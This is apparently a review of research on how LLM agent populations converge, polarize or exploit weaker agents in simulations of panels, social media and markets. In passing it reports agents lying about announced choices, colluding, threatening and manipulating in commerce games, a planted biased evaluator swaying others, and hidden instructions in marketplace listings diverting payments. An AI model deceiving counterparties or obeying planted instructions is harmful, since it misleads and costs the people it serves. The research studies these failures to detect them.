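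*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that base models also strongly favor certain answers when given the right prompt. The researchers asked three base models to complete a metaphor about time. With a plain prompt, the answers varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, 87 percent of Llama's metaphors called time a river, while 85 percent of Olmo's and 76 percent of Qwen's called it a thief. In all three models, the most common image for doubt was a shadow, and the most common for language was a bridge.

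Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that avoided the topics and images under study. The fine-tuned model still developed favorite images for four of the five topics, so these must have come from pretraining. They then added one example for each topic. When the example used the model's existing favorite image, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent, but when it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1 to 12 percent. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model learned the comparison only after five to seven copies.

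These experiments show that fine-tuning can amplify a model's existing favorites much more easily than it can introduce new ones. But they cover only five metaphors, and chatbot developers fine-tune on far more data. The training data of recent base models also includes text written by chatbots, so an opening like "Sure! Happy to help." may lead them to imitate post-trained models.

The two papers' results are compatible. A base model gives a narrow range of answers when the prompt calls for an assistant and a wider range otherwise, while a post-trained model answers as an assistant nearly every time. On this reading, post-training makes this narrow way of answering the default, and many of the most common answers come from pretraining.

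Personas don't fully undo that default. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) put 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey to three base models and their post-trained versions, which answered in the roles of six American groups, such as Democrats and people with high incomes. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their human size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The post-trained models' answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' answers, even at a temperature of 1.5. This matches the combination of flattening and caricature in the earlier persona tests and suggests that post-training causes much of it. Extra training to play characters isn't a simple fix, since it reduced coverage of human answers in the personality tests by Xiao and colleagues.

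Post-trained models retain knowledge of how people differ. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models to state what percentage of each group would choose each answer, the post-trained versions were generally more accurate. The researchers suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a voter, so the same assistant character shapes every voter. They also offer a simpler explanation, that post-training makes all output less random, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

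### Does talking cause the changes that follow it?

Talking makes agents more alike, on top of any similarity they start with. The simplest explanation is that models tend to agree. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model sees other agents' answers before giving its own. Models followed the others more often when a unanimous group was larger and sounded more confident, and when they were less certain themselves. In one experiment, all 11 models tested tended to follow the others, though larger models did so less. However, an earlier study that looked at agreement with users instead of other agents found that it increased with model size.

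*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this behavior largely to post-training that rewards helpfulness and discourages dissent. This is plausible, especially since the review of herding cites evidence that human raters favor answers that agree with the user. But to show that agreement-seeking makes a group converge, researchers have to compare agents that read each other with agents that don't.

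In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with five copies of GPT-4o answering multiple-choice questions. They took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed and asked each copy to answer again under three separate conditions. In one it only reconsidered its own answer, in another it saw the other copies' choices, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well. The copies changed 37 percent of their answers when they only reconsidered. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, they switched 29.3 percent to another copy's choice in the condition where they saw the others' choices.

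Agents therefore do influence one another, but a before-and-after comparison overstates how much. Of the changes agents made after seeing the others' choices, 55 percent were on questions where the same agent also changed its answer when reconsidering alone. The rate of change without contact varies widely by model, from 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus. A tester who measures convergence by polling agents privately before and after a discussion also needs a control group that reconsiders without discussion.

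Following others can also be sensible. Of the 960 switches to another agent's choice, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another test, Hao and colleagues chose what the other four agents would say. Accuracy was 14 percent when one of the four gave the right answer, 61 percent when two did and 89 percent when three did. The agents largely followed whichever answer had more support, so discussion helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was correct 77.35 percent of the time after agents shared their reasoning, the same as after they reconsidered alone.

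### Narrowing without anyone to agree with

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied conversations without multiple-choice questions or any other task that would give agents something to agree on. They had three copies of the same model talk to each other with no topic, goal or assigned roles. They ran three of these conversations, each 1,000 rounds long, for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding and measured how far the conversation had moved from its first block. They also tested possible remedies in shorter runs of 200 rounds. The study covered ten models in all.

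The agents kept using new words, but their meaning stopped moving away from the starting point. On average, the second half of a conversation was only 0.19 from the first ten rounds, on a scale where 0 means the same direction in the embedding and 1 means unrelated directions. Reddit discussions on matched topics, with the same amount of text, moved 0.14 farther from their starting point.

A separate measure counts the distinct meanings in a stretch of text, relative to its length. It fell by 0.02 during the agents' conversations, while agents scored 0.31 lower than people. The two comparisons divide the text differently, but most of the shortage of distinct meanings seems to have existed early on, with conversation adding a little to it.

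Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention:

- Changes to how the model writes: temperature, length of output, and a method of choosing tokens that avoids repeating earlier text.
- Changes to what agents read: removing their memory, retrieving more varied memories, rewriting prompts and personas, and inserting random material every 30 rounds.
- Changes to the model: versions with fewer safety restrictions, internal steering against flattery, and reinforcement learning that rewards variety.
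- Changes to the group: mixing models, varying the number of agents, and using other simulation software.

None of the interventions reliably restored variety that made sense. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the model Phi-4's vocabulary 36 times as large but cut the movement in meaning from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning made separate conversations differ more, because each one broke down into its own kind of nonsense. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also tried only one or a few versions of each intervention.

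Agreement-seeking doesn't fully explain these results. The steering reduced flattery by 58 percent in a Llama model without slowing the narrowing, and the versions with fewer safety restrictions narrowed too. A single model that kept reading its own output also showed the same early movement followed by a plateau, so the effect doesn't require conversation with other agents.

Kong and colleagues propose a cause in text generation itself. A phrase that appears often in a conversation becomes more likely to appear again, and each repetition makes it more likely still. Consistent with this, nearly all the words that were common early in a conversation survived, while rare ones disappeared. Inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found components called induction heads, which look up an earlier passage similar to the current one and make the text that followed it more likely to be repeated.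 In 61 percent of 759 such lookups, that text was the model's top choice, and the lookups grew somewhat stronger as the conversation went on.

This mechanism is still an inference. Kong and colleagues observed the components at work, but they don't report switching them off to see whether the narrowing stops. Their measure tracks the range of a conversation, not the agents' opinions on a question. Agents could stay on one subject for 1,000 rounds and still disagree about it.

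Different models narrow in different directions. Over 200 rounds, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved toward collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved toward individualist language. A tester who ran a simulated society on one of these models could mistake the model's drift for an effect of the society's rules.

### What happens to panels that have a job to do

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied convergence in groups that companies and institutions might actually use. In each group, several agents with different personas score the same item, read a shared update containing one another's comments or a summary of them, and score again, for five rounds. The researchers define three measures:

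- **Conformity** means that the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- **Polarization** means that the group's average moves closer to an end of the scale. In ordinary use, the word describes a group splitting into opposing camps, but here a panel split evenly between the lowest and highest scores is not polarized at all, because its average lies in the middle.
- **Inertia** means that the average changes less between one pair of rounds than it did between the previous pair.

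Imagine four agents scoring a job candidate from 1 to 5:

| Round | Scores | Variance | Average | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.25 | 3.50 | – |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.19 | 4.25 | 0.25 |

This panel shows all three, but so would a panel that was gradually discovering how good the candidate is. The measures alone can't show that anything has gone wrong, so Ganesh and colleagues also looked for specific harms.

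They ran nine models on writing code and seven each on hiring and peer review, with ten trials per setup. In most setups, the variance of scores fell by about half or more. The average moved toward an extreme by up to half a point, and the change in the last round was less than about a fifth of the change in the first. Polarization was weakest in hiring, which is also the easiest case to interpret because the résumé stays the same between rounds. In the other two tasks, an agent revises the code or answers the reviewers, so scores may change for good reasons.

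For the coding task, one agent wrote programs from 280 prompts designed to invite security flaws. Four reviewers judged security, correctness, efficiency and readability, and the writer revised the code in response. An automatic scanner then counted the flaws. The process cut the overall rate of flaws by up to half. But in code that the reviewers considered ready to use, some types of flaw became more common over the rounds. One lets an attacker redirect visitors to another website, and another lets them insert false entries into a program's log. The writer kept reintroducing these flaws while the reviewers grew more confident in the code. Several of the same types became more common with different models, so separate companies could end up with the same weaknesses.

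The hiring experiment tested influence directly. Ganesh and colleagues made 40 versions of each of 200 résumés, changing only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. For two rounds, they secretly instructed one of the four evaluators to favor candidates according to stereotypes and to justify its scores confidently in professional terms. The other evaluators' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers removed the instructions. In further tests on one model, bias lasted longer when the biased agent stayed longer, and bias in early rounds affected the final decision more than bias in later ones.

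Because the researchers controlled when the biased instructions appeared and disappeared, this is strong evidence that one agent can change the others. Why it happens is less certain. Ganesh and colleagues argue that conformity spreads the bias, polarization strengthens it and inertia preserves it, but these three measures describe how the scores move and don't identify a mechanism inside the agents. The biased agent's confident tone may also have helped sway the others, given the earlier finding that models follow confident peers more often.

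In a peer review experiment, three agents scored 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, while a fourth summarized the discussion and a fifth replied for the paper's author. The gap in average scores between research areas widened over the rounds, and the same areas gained or lost under every model. Papers in some areas may have been better, so the initial gap isn't proof of unfairness. The widening is more worrying, because small initial preferences grew into larger differences. But it's unclear how much of the widening came from discussion, because there was no comparison group of reviewers that scored again in isolation.

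Ganesh and colleagues also tested two obvious ways to add variety. Running the same panel ten times with different random draws changed individual scores and details of the code, but the harms recurred. Mixing models from different developers didn't remove the harms in any of the three tasks either. The researchers attribute this to blind spots that the models share. That explanation fits the coding results, where the same flaws increased with different models. The hiring result could occur without a shared blind spot, because every evaluator reads the biased agent's arguments, whichever model it runs on.

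## When does sameness hide polarization?

Discussion can also polarize a population instead of bringing it to agreement. "Polarize" here means to split into separate camps, whereas in the panels of Ganesh and colleagues the average drifted toward one end of a scale. People who test a social media feed or a persuasion campaign often want to know whether it will split a population. Simulations can predict a split that won't happen or miss one that will, depending on how far apart the agents start and how readily they give way.

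### How a narrow start turns a split into a consensus

In a model that Hegselmann and Krause published in 2002, agents listen only to those who already think roughly as they do. Each opinion is a number, for example from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favor). In every round, each agent moves to the average of all opinions, its own included, that lie within a set distance ε of its own:

new opinion of agent i = average of xⱼ over all agents j with |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

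In the bounded-confidence model, agents average only opinions close enough to their own. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with DeGroot's older model, in which agents average the opinions of everyone they are linked to, however much they disagree. DeGroot's agents reach consensus from a wide range of starting points, while bounded-confidence agents can either reach consensus or split into lasting camps.

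With ε = 0.25, six agents start with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The lower three are within 0.2 of one another, as are the upper three, but 0.3 and 0.7 are 0.4 apart. The lower three therefore move to their average of 0.2 and the upper three to 0.8. The two groups are now 0.6 apart, which is more than ε, so neither influences the other and their opinions stop changing.

Shrinking the same opinions to a fifth of their distance from 0.5 gives 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58. The two most distant agents are now only 0.16 apart, so everyone listens to everyone, and all six move to 0.5 in one round. The average is 0.5 in both populations from start to finish, so it doesn't show the split.

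Shrinking the spread of opinions to a fifth divides their variance by 25, which is within the 20- to 300-fold shortfall reported in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*. Shrinking it by only 37.5 percent would bring the agents that began at 0.3 and 0.7 close enough to influence each other, and over a few rounds they would draw the rest together. Not every reported shortfall is that large. In the European survey comparison by Suchecki and Florès, the standard deviation of GPT-5-mini's answers was about 21 percent below the human one, a reduction too small to remove the split.

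Shrinking the range of opinions to a fifth has the same effect as making ε five times as large. A simulation can therefore miss a split because its agents start too close together or because they accept opinions too far from their own. In a related model, where agents' opinions and actions influence each other, a large ε leads to consensus and a small one leaves some agents isolated, with opinions that never change (*On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence*, 2026).

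Caricature causes the opposite error. If real voters hold the squeezed opinions, but the personas exaggerate their parties' views so much that the agents start at 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9, the simulation predicts two camps where the voters would have agreed.

Real people don't average numbers, and Ju and colleagues note that such models don't consistently reproduce real-world outcomes. The example shows how the error can arise, but experiments are needed to determine whether language-model agents make it.

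### Agents that drift together

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with ten GPT-3.5 agents. Each agent had a persona with an age, an occupation, a political leaning and a starting opinion. The agents discussed 15 claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A separate model then rated the reaction from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The starting opinions were evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

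The researchers worded each claim once as a falsehood and once as the truth. In some runs, they also gave the agents confirmation bias, a tendency to favor information that fits their beliefs. The weak version made agents "more likely to believe" such information, and the strong version told them to dismiss everything else. The table shows the final opinions.

| Confirmation bias | False claim: average | False claim: spread | True claim: average | True claim: spread |
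|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the added bias, the spread fell by more than half, and the agents drifted toward the accepted answer. Conversation was only part of the cause, because agents that never interacted but answered the same question ten times drifted in the same direction. When all ten agents started convinced that global warming is a hoax, they ended at −1.3 on that claim. The strong instruction kept the spread close to its starting value, at least for true claims, but it preserved disagreement the researchers had put in rather than producing a split.

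People might also converge on such questions, so the experiment needed a human comparison. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put 2,792 Americans into groups of four to discuss 107 topics. Participants rated a claim privately, wrote short posts, chatted with each of the other three members in turn and rated the claim again. The researchers then built an agent for each participant from their demographic profile, starting opinion, reasons and first post, and had the agents hold the conversations instead.

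The study compared 31 human groups with their GPT-4o-mini counterparts on seven mostly false claims, such as that the planets' positions at birth influence personality. The spread of private opinions shrank significantly among the agents but not among the people. The average private opinion didn't change significantly for either, so here too the averages didn't reveal the narrowing. Both people and agents moved toward their first partner's opinion, but the agents did so more consistently, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.41 for people.

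These agents started with their participants' own opinions, so a narrow range of starting opinions can't explain the result. The variety disappeared during the discussion, as it would if ε were too large. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) separates the effect of discussion from that of reconsideration alone. Of the groups that began divided, 94 to 99 percent were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36 percent when the agents only reflected on their own answers.

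Agents tend to agree even when they aren't instructed to. In 362 debates between agents running on a small Llama model, *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found an average similarity of 0.88 between final positions after three rounds. But that score measures how close texts are in meaning, and two texts on the same subject can score as similar while taking different sides.

Agents may also settle on an opinion that their starting opinions don't predict. In DeGroot's model, the final consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and well-connected agents count for more. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that the shape of the network predicted how fast agents agreed but not what they agreed on. The consensus depended mainly on the subject and the model's biases, and hardly at all on the starting opinions.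 In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents on some models moved outside the range of the starting opinions, which can't happen through averaging. With such models, more varied personas would at best delay the consensus.

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that traced convergence to agents' tendency to accept arguments more readily than reject them. But the agents were deliberately uniform, and any of them could meet any other. Agents that can choose whom they interact with, as people do, behave differently.

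### Agents that split

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported an early case in which agents moved to extreme positions when researchers placed them in echo chambers, where they heard mostly opinions like their own. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let agents form their own echo chambers. They gave 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents no personas, only an opinion on party support, gun control or an abortion ban. These starting opinions roughly followed a bell curve, with 40 percent of agents neutral. In each round, agents wrote down reasons for their opinion, picked a contact or a stranger to persuade, and updated their opinions after reading the messages they received. They could also drop contacts.

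The neutral share fell to 22.5 percent on party support, 0.4 percent on gun control and 5.1 percent on abortion, and the other agents split into left and right camps. The left camp was larger, which Piao and colleagues traced to the model. When two right-leaning agents talked, one occasionally became left-leaning, but no left-leaning agent became right-leaning after talking with another left-leaning agent. The camps were roughly equal in size after the researchers told agents to check that their messages and new opinions were consistent, and to rewrite them if not.

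Caricatured personas can't explain this split, because the agents had none. The network explains much of it. Two camps survived only when agents could choose their partners, and by the end 48.5 to 88.3 percent of interactions took place within a camp. When Piao and colleagues substituted a random or unchanging network, one camp took over the population. The topics may have contributed too, since a model's training data contain a great deal of partisan argument about guns and abortion. It would be useful to repeat the test on a less partisan topic, such as a local tax.

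Piao and colleagues also tried to reduce polarization in a population that had already split. Telling agents to be open-minded lowered the polarization score by 11.8 percent, and neutral messages from influential accounts lowered it by 8.8 percent. This score is the average distance from neutral, so it would be highest if everyone agreed on the same extreme. A lower score means milder opinions, but the camps may still be separate.

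The choice of model can matter as much as the network that connects the agents. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) describes debates among 100 agents about whether a ship is still the same ship once all its parts have been replaced. Half the agents started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree". The debates ran on five networks, ranging from one that linked agents only to the other side to one that linked them only to their own.

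On networks that mixed the two sides, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B gave up their extreme opinions within about 20 rounds, and most came to agree or mildly agree. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B stayed split 50–50 on every network. A tester would have reported reconciliation with Llama and permanent division with Gemma. Gemma's agents began to change their opinions only when the prompt included their neighbors' opinions, and then mainly on networks with many links between the sides. Since Gemma's agents were split from the start, the split shows that they resisted changing their opinions, not that they became polarized.

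Some simulations build the clustering into their rules. In *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), each agent connects to a fixed number of nearest neighbors. Echo chambers formed whatever the starting network or mix of agents, and the mix affected only how deep the division was. For one population discussing gun control, a randomly rewired network with the same number of links per agent reached 44 percent of the original network's clustering score, so almost half the score reflected the rule rather than the agents' opinions. The echo-chamber simulation that *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) re-ran with other designs also built in clustering, by showing agents only neighbors who shared their beliefs.

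Clustering also occurs outside the laboratory. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy analyzed a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social platform for AI agents, covering 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents. Similar agents tended to connect, and connected agents influenced one another. A test of such a platform should reproduce that clustering, even if people would cluster differently.

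Experiments in which agents converged and experiments in which they split also used different numbers of agents, which makes them hard to compare. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse them, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. So we can't infer from ten agents agreeing what 1,000 would do, even if they all run on the same model.

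### Camps that come from the personas

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 agents, using GPT-4o-mini and personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. Agents could post about the news, repost and follow one another. To measure how far the follower network divided along party lines, the researchers used the E–I index:

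E–I = (cross-party links − same-party links) / (cross-party links + same-party links)

It runs from −1, when every link stays within a party, to 1, when every link crosses. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 8 percent of links crossed party lines. This is a split in who follows whom, and the simulation didn't measure whether opinions moved apart.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problem may lie in the basic design of social media, because the network divided even on such a simple platform. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, tested another explanation, the content of the personas. The personas contain lines such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of people and institutions that the agent loves or hates. Using the same framework, again with 500 agents on GPT-4o-mini, Michailidis and Santos removed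 the love and hate lists, then the party label, then the agent's past vote. They kept milder information, such as "slightly liberal" and the problems the agent considered most important.

Removing the lists and the party label from the agents' private instructions significantly increased cross-party links, and removing the past vote as well increased them further. Removing the same lines from the biographies that other agents could see made no significant difference. Much of the original division therefore came from agents treating a few lines of their personas as orders.

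Michailidis and Santos cite 2016 research on Twitter in which 20 to 33 percent of partisan following crossed party lines, whereas their full personas produced almost no such following. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the best intervention promoted posts that showed empathy and reasoning. It raised the index to −0.74, which means that about 13 percent of links crossed party lines. Even with this intervention, the simulated platform was more divided than Twitter was in the 2016 research, though Twitter's figure may differ today.

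The shortened personas still aren't realistic. Real people have party loyalties and remember how they voted, yet they still follow people from the other party. Deleting these facts from the personas brings the number of cross-party links closer to the number among humans, but it doesn't reproduce the reasons people form those links.

Other researchers try to create disagreement by giving agents different values. *Human Values Matter* (2026) strengthened or weakened basic values in a simulated community. Strengthening benevolence in every agent made the community more stable, while strengthening tradition made it less stable. When only some agents held a value, the effect of increasing their number depended on the value. Results from a community where everyone shares a value therefore don't reliably predict how a community will behave when a third of its members hold it.

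Such experiments also assume that agents adopt the values in their instructions. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tests this with personas drawn from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Its title places the failure before any discussion begins. If agents never adopt the assigned values, a tester may believe that a diverse community converged when it was never diverse.

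### Testing a feed or a campaign

Simulations appeal to researchers because experiments on people are slow and expensive. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that experiments with browser extensions require software and consenting users, and that platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. The study therefore compares several changes to a feed on agents before any are tested on people. In this kind of screening, it matters a lot whether the agents are more likely to hide polarization or exaggerate it. They hide it when their opinions are too uniform and exaggerate it when their opinions are caricatures, and either can happen even when their average opinion matches the human average.

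Suppose a company is considering a feed that shows users more posts from the other party. If it tests with flattened agents, the existing feed will look harmless because the agents would agree under any feed, so the company will see no reason to change it. The new feed will look useless if the agents are caricatured instead. Larooij and Törnberg found that boosting posts from the other party had little effect on any outcome. But Michailidis and Santos got more cross-party links with the same feed just by shortening the personas, so the earlier result may be weak evidence of how people would respond.

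Findings that don't depend on political identity are probably more reliable. When Larooij and Törnberg showed posts in chronological order, followers became much less concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all accounts have equally many followers and approaches 1 when a single account has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Chronological order breaks a loop in which popular posts become more visible and therefore more popular, and that loop would occur whatever the users' political views. The same change also strengthened the link between partisanship and influence, but that result depends much more on how the agents play partisans.

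Flattening can reverse the predicted effect of a persuasion campaign. Suppose the same six agents, with ε = 0.25, all receive a message at 0.66 that moves anyone within 0.25 of it halfway toward it. In the squeezed population, the message moves all six agents, and average support rises from 0.50 to 0.58. In the original population, it moves only the three supporters, whose average falls from 0.80 to 0.73 because the message is milder than their own views. The three opponents don't move, so average support drops to 0.465. A company that tested its campaign on the squeezed population would expect to gain support but would lose some in the original population.

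The GPT-3.5 agents of 2023 moved toward the accepted facts even when all of them began with a false belief. In a disinformation test on such agents, a false story would appear to die out by itself, and the test would miss the people who go on believing it.

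## When does sameness hide the exploitation of minorities and weaker parties?

Exploitation requires a difference between two parties. One may bargain better or know more, or the other may give way sooner or need the deal more. If every agent in a test runs on the same model with similar instructions, most of these differences disappear, along with the exploitation that depends on them.

### Equal and unequal bargainers

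Suppose agents bargain in pairs over how to divide $100. Two equally skilled agents split it 50–50, whether both are strong or both are weak. A strong agent that meets a weak one takes $65 and leaves $35. A tester who tests a market made up only of copies of one agent, strong or weak, will see only even splits and report no harm.

Adding a few weak agents doesn't help much if the tester looks only at averages. In a market of 95 strong and 5 weak agents, where everyone bargains once with everyone else, the results are:

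| Agents | Average received per deal |
|---|---|
| Weak | $35.60 |
| Strong | $50.80 |
| All | $50.00 |

The overall average is always $50, because whatever one agent loses, another gains. The average distance from an even split is only slightly more informative. It is about $1.40, because 475 of the 4,950 deals pair a strong agent with a weak one, although each weak agent loses more than $14 per deal. To see the harm, the tester has to report the weak agents' results separately.

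### What happens when unequal agents meet

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, came close to testing this directly. In one of their games, the Diner's Dilemma, five agents share a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either a cheap or an expensive dish. If the table orders k expensive dishes, the payoffs are:

cheap dish: 3 − 1.2k

expensive dish: 8 − 1.2k

An agent earns more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, but each of the five earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Each agent announces its choice to the others before ordering, but can then order something else.

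Groups of five Llama-4-Maverick agents earned an average of 2.99 each, and groups of five GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00. These tests suggest that a user would be better off with a Llama agent, but they don't show how little it earns when outnumbered by other models. A lone Llama agent earned 0.82 among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which earned 2.62 each. These payoffs imply that the majority ordered the expensive dish in practically every round, while the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT and 52 percent with Claude.

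Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models treat announcements. Llama agents tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, while GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. The Llama agent earned even less when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements. But the gap was much smaller in the other games, and a lone Claude agent among GPT agents earned exactly as much as they did. Mixing models therefore reveals exploitation only when the models differ in a way that affects the game.

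Weaker agents also get worse prices when they negotiate with stronger ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiated over real electronics, vehicles and houses, and only the seller knew the wholesale price. DeepSeek-R1 first played both sides, then GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models replaced it on one side. The weaker sellers accepted prices 7 to 14 percent lower, and the weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more. The sellers' profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, because the wholesale cost stayed the same. But the comparison covers only 39 negotiations, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so houses must account for most of the difference.

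Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade goods that people actually owned. The company recruited 69 employees, asked what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with a budget of $100. The agents then traded without human help in four parallel markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

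For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for one participant's broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. This gap could not have appeared in the all-Opus markets, even though they had the same people, goods and instructions.

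The participants with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could be due to chance, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference. Nobody knew which model had represented them, as may often be the case with commercial agents, so a company can't rely on complaints to reveal such a gap.

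Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. A tester who gave one model "tough" and "timid" personas might therefore fail to reproduce the inequality between Opus and Haiku. But Anthropic notes that a 2025 study found that prompts affect how well agents negotiate.

### Which differences matter

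A weak party's tendency to give way may matter more than a strong party's skill. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), 15 agents played 1,049 games in which one agent asked another, the holder, for money. The holder started with $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. The holder's identity explained 47 percent of the variance in the amount transferred, and the asker's explained 2 percent. A few extreme holders account for part of this gap. Without the three that never lost a game and two that the researchers had fine-tuned, the figures were 22 and 4 percent.

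A tester who puts a skilled manipulator into a population of holders that rarely give in will therefore find little harm. The tester also needs to include agents that give in easily, which ordinary training can produce. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, data that a company might use to build a fundraising assistant. As a holder, the original model gave away 12 percent of its money, while the fine-tuned model gave away 84 percent. The dialogues contained almost no refusals, which may be why the model stopped refusing. A standard safety test of harmful requests would not detect the change, because none of the requests in the game were prohibited.

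Agents running on the same model can also get unequal results if their circumstances differ. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents earned 13.7 percent more on average across seven bargaining games when their users took part. A user who was present but contributed nothing made no difference. People with less time to supervise their agents may therefore get worse deals from the same product. Testers can study this without adding a second model.

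Unequal information can have a similar effect. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the information gap between a supplier and a purchaser. A large gap led to exploitation, while a moderate one could make the market fail. But *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to use what they know. Agents told what the other side wanted understood this early on but did not reliably get a better deal.

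Some unfairness is visible even in a uniform population because it comes from a weakness that every agent shares. In Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants and contractors. Every model chose the first offer it received at least 60 percent of the time, which gave fast businesses a large advantage over slower ones with better offers. A tester could discover this by testing any one of the models.

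Vulnerability to manipulation varied much more. Bansal and colleagues put fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions into some businesses' descriptions. These manipulations had almost no effect on customer agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the hidden instructions often diverted all payments by agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models. A test using only Sonnet 4.5 would miss the danger to customers with cheaper agents.

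Stronger agents don't necessarily single out weaker ones. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,583 emails among agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses on 13 models. They classified 12.6 percent of the emails as containing false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. More capable models were no more likely to target weaker ones with such emails. Agents were more likely to send them when stock was low or after the other agent had sent a dishonest or threatening email. This is evidence against one form of exploitation, but an agent can also get a better price without lying or threatening anyone.

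### Simulated minorities and real ones

Testers also use agents to represent people who may be at a disadvantage, including members of minority groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well models do this. They compared 3,200 Americans' answers to open-ended questions with those of four models playing members of 16 demographic groups. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated someone from a group they didn't belong to.

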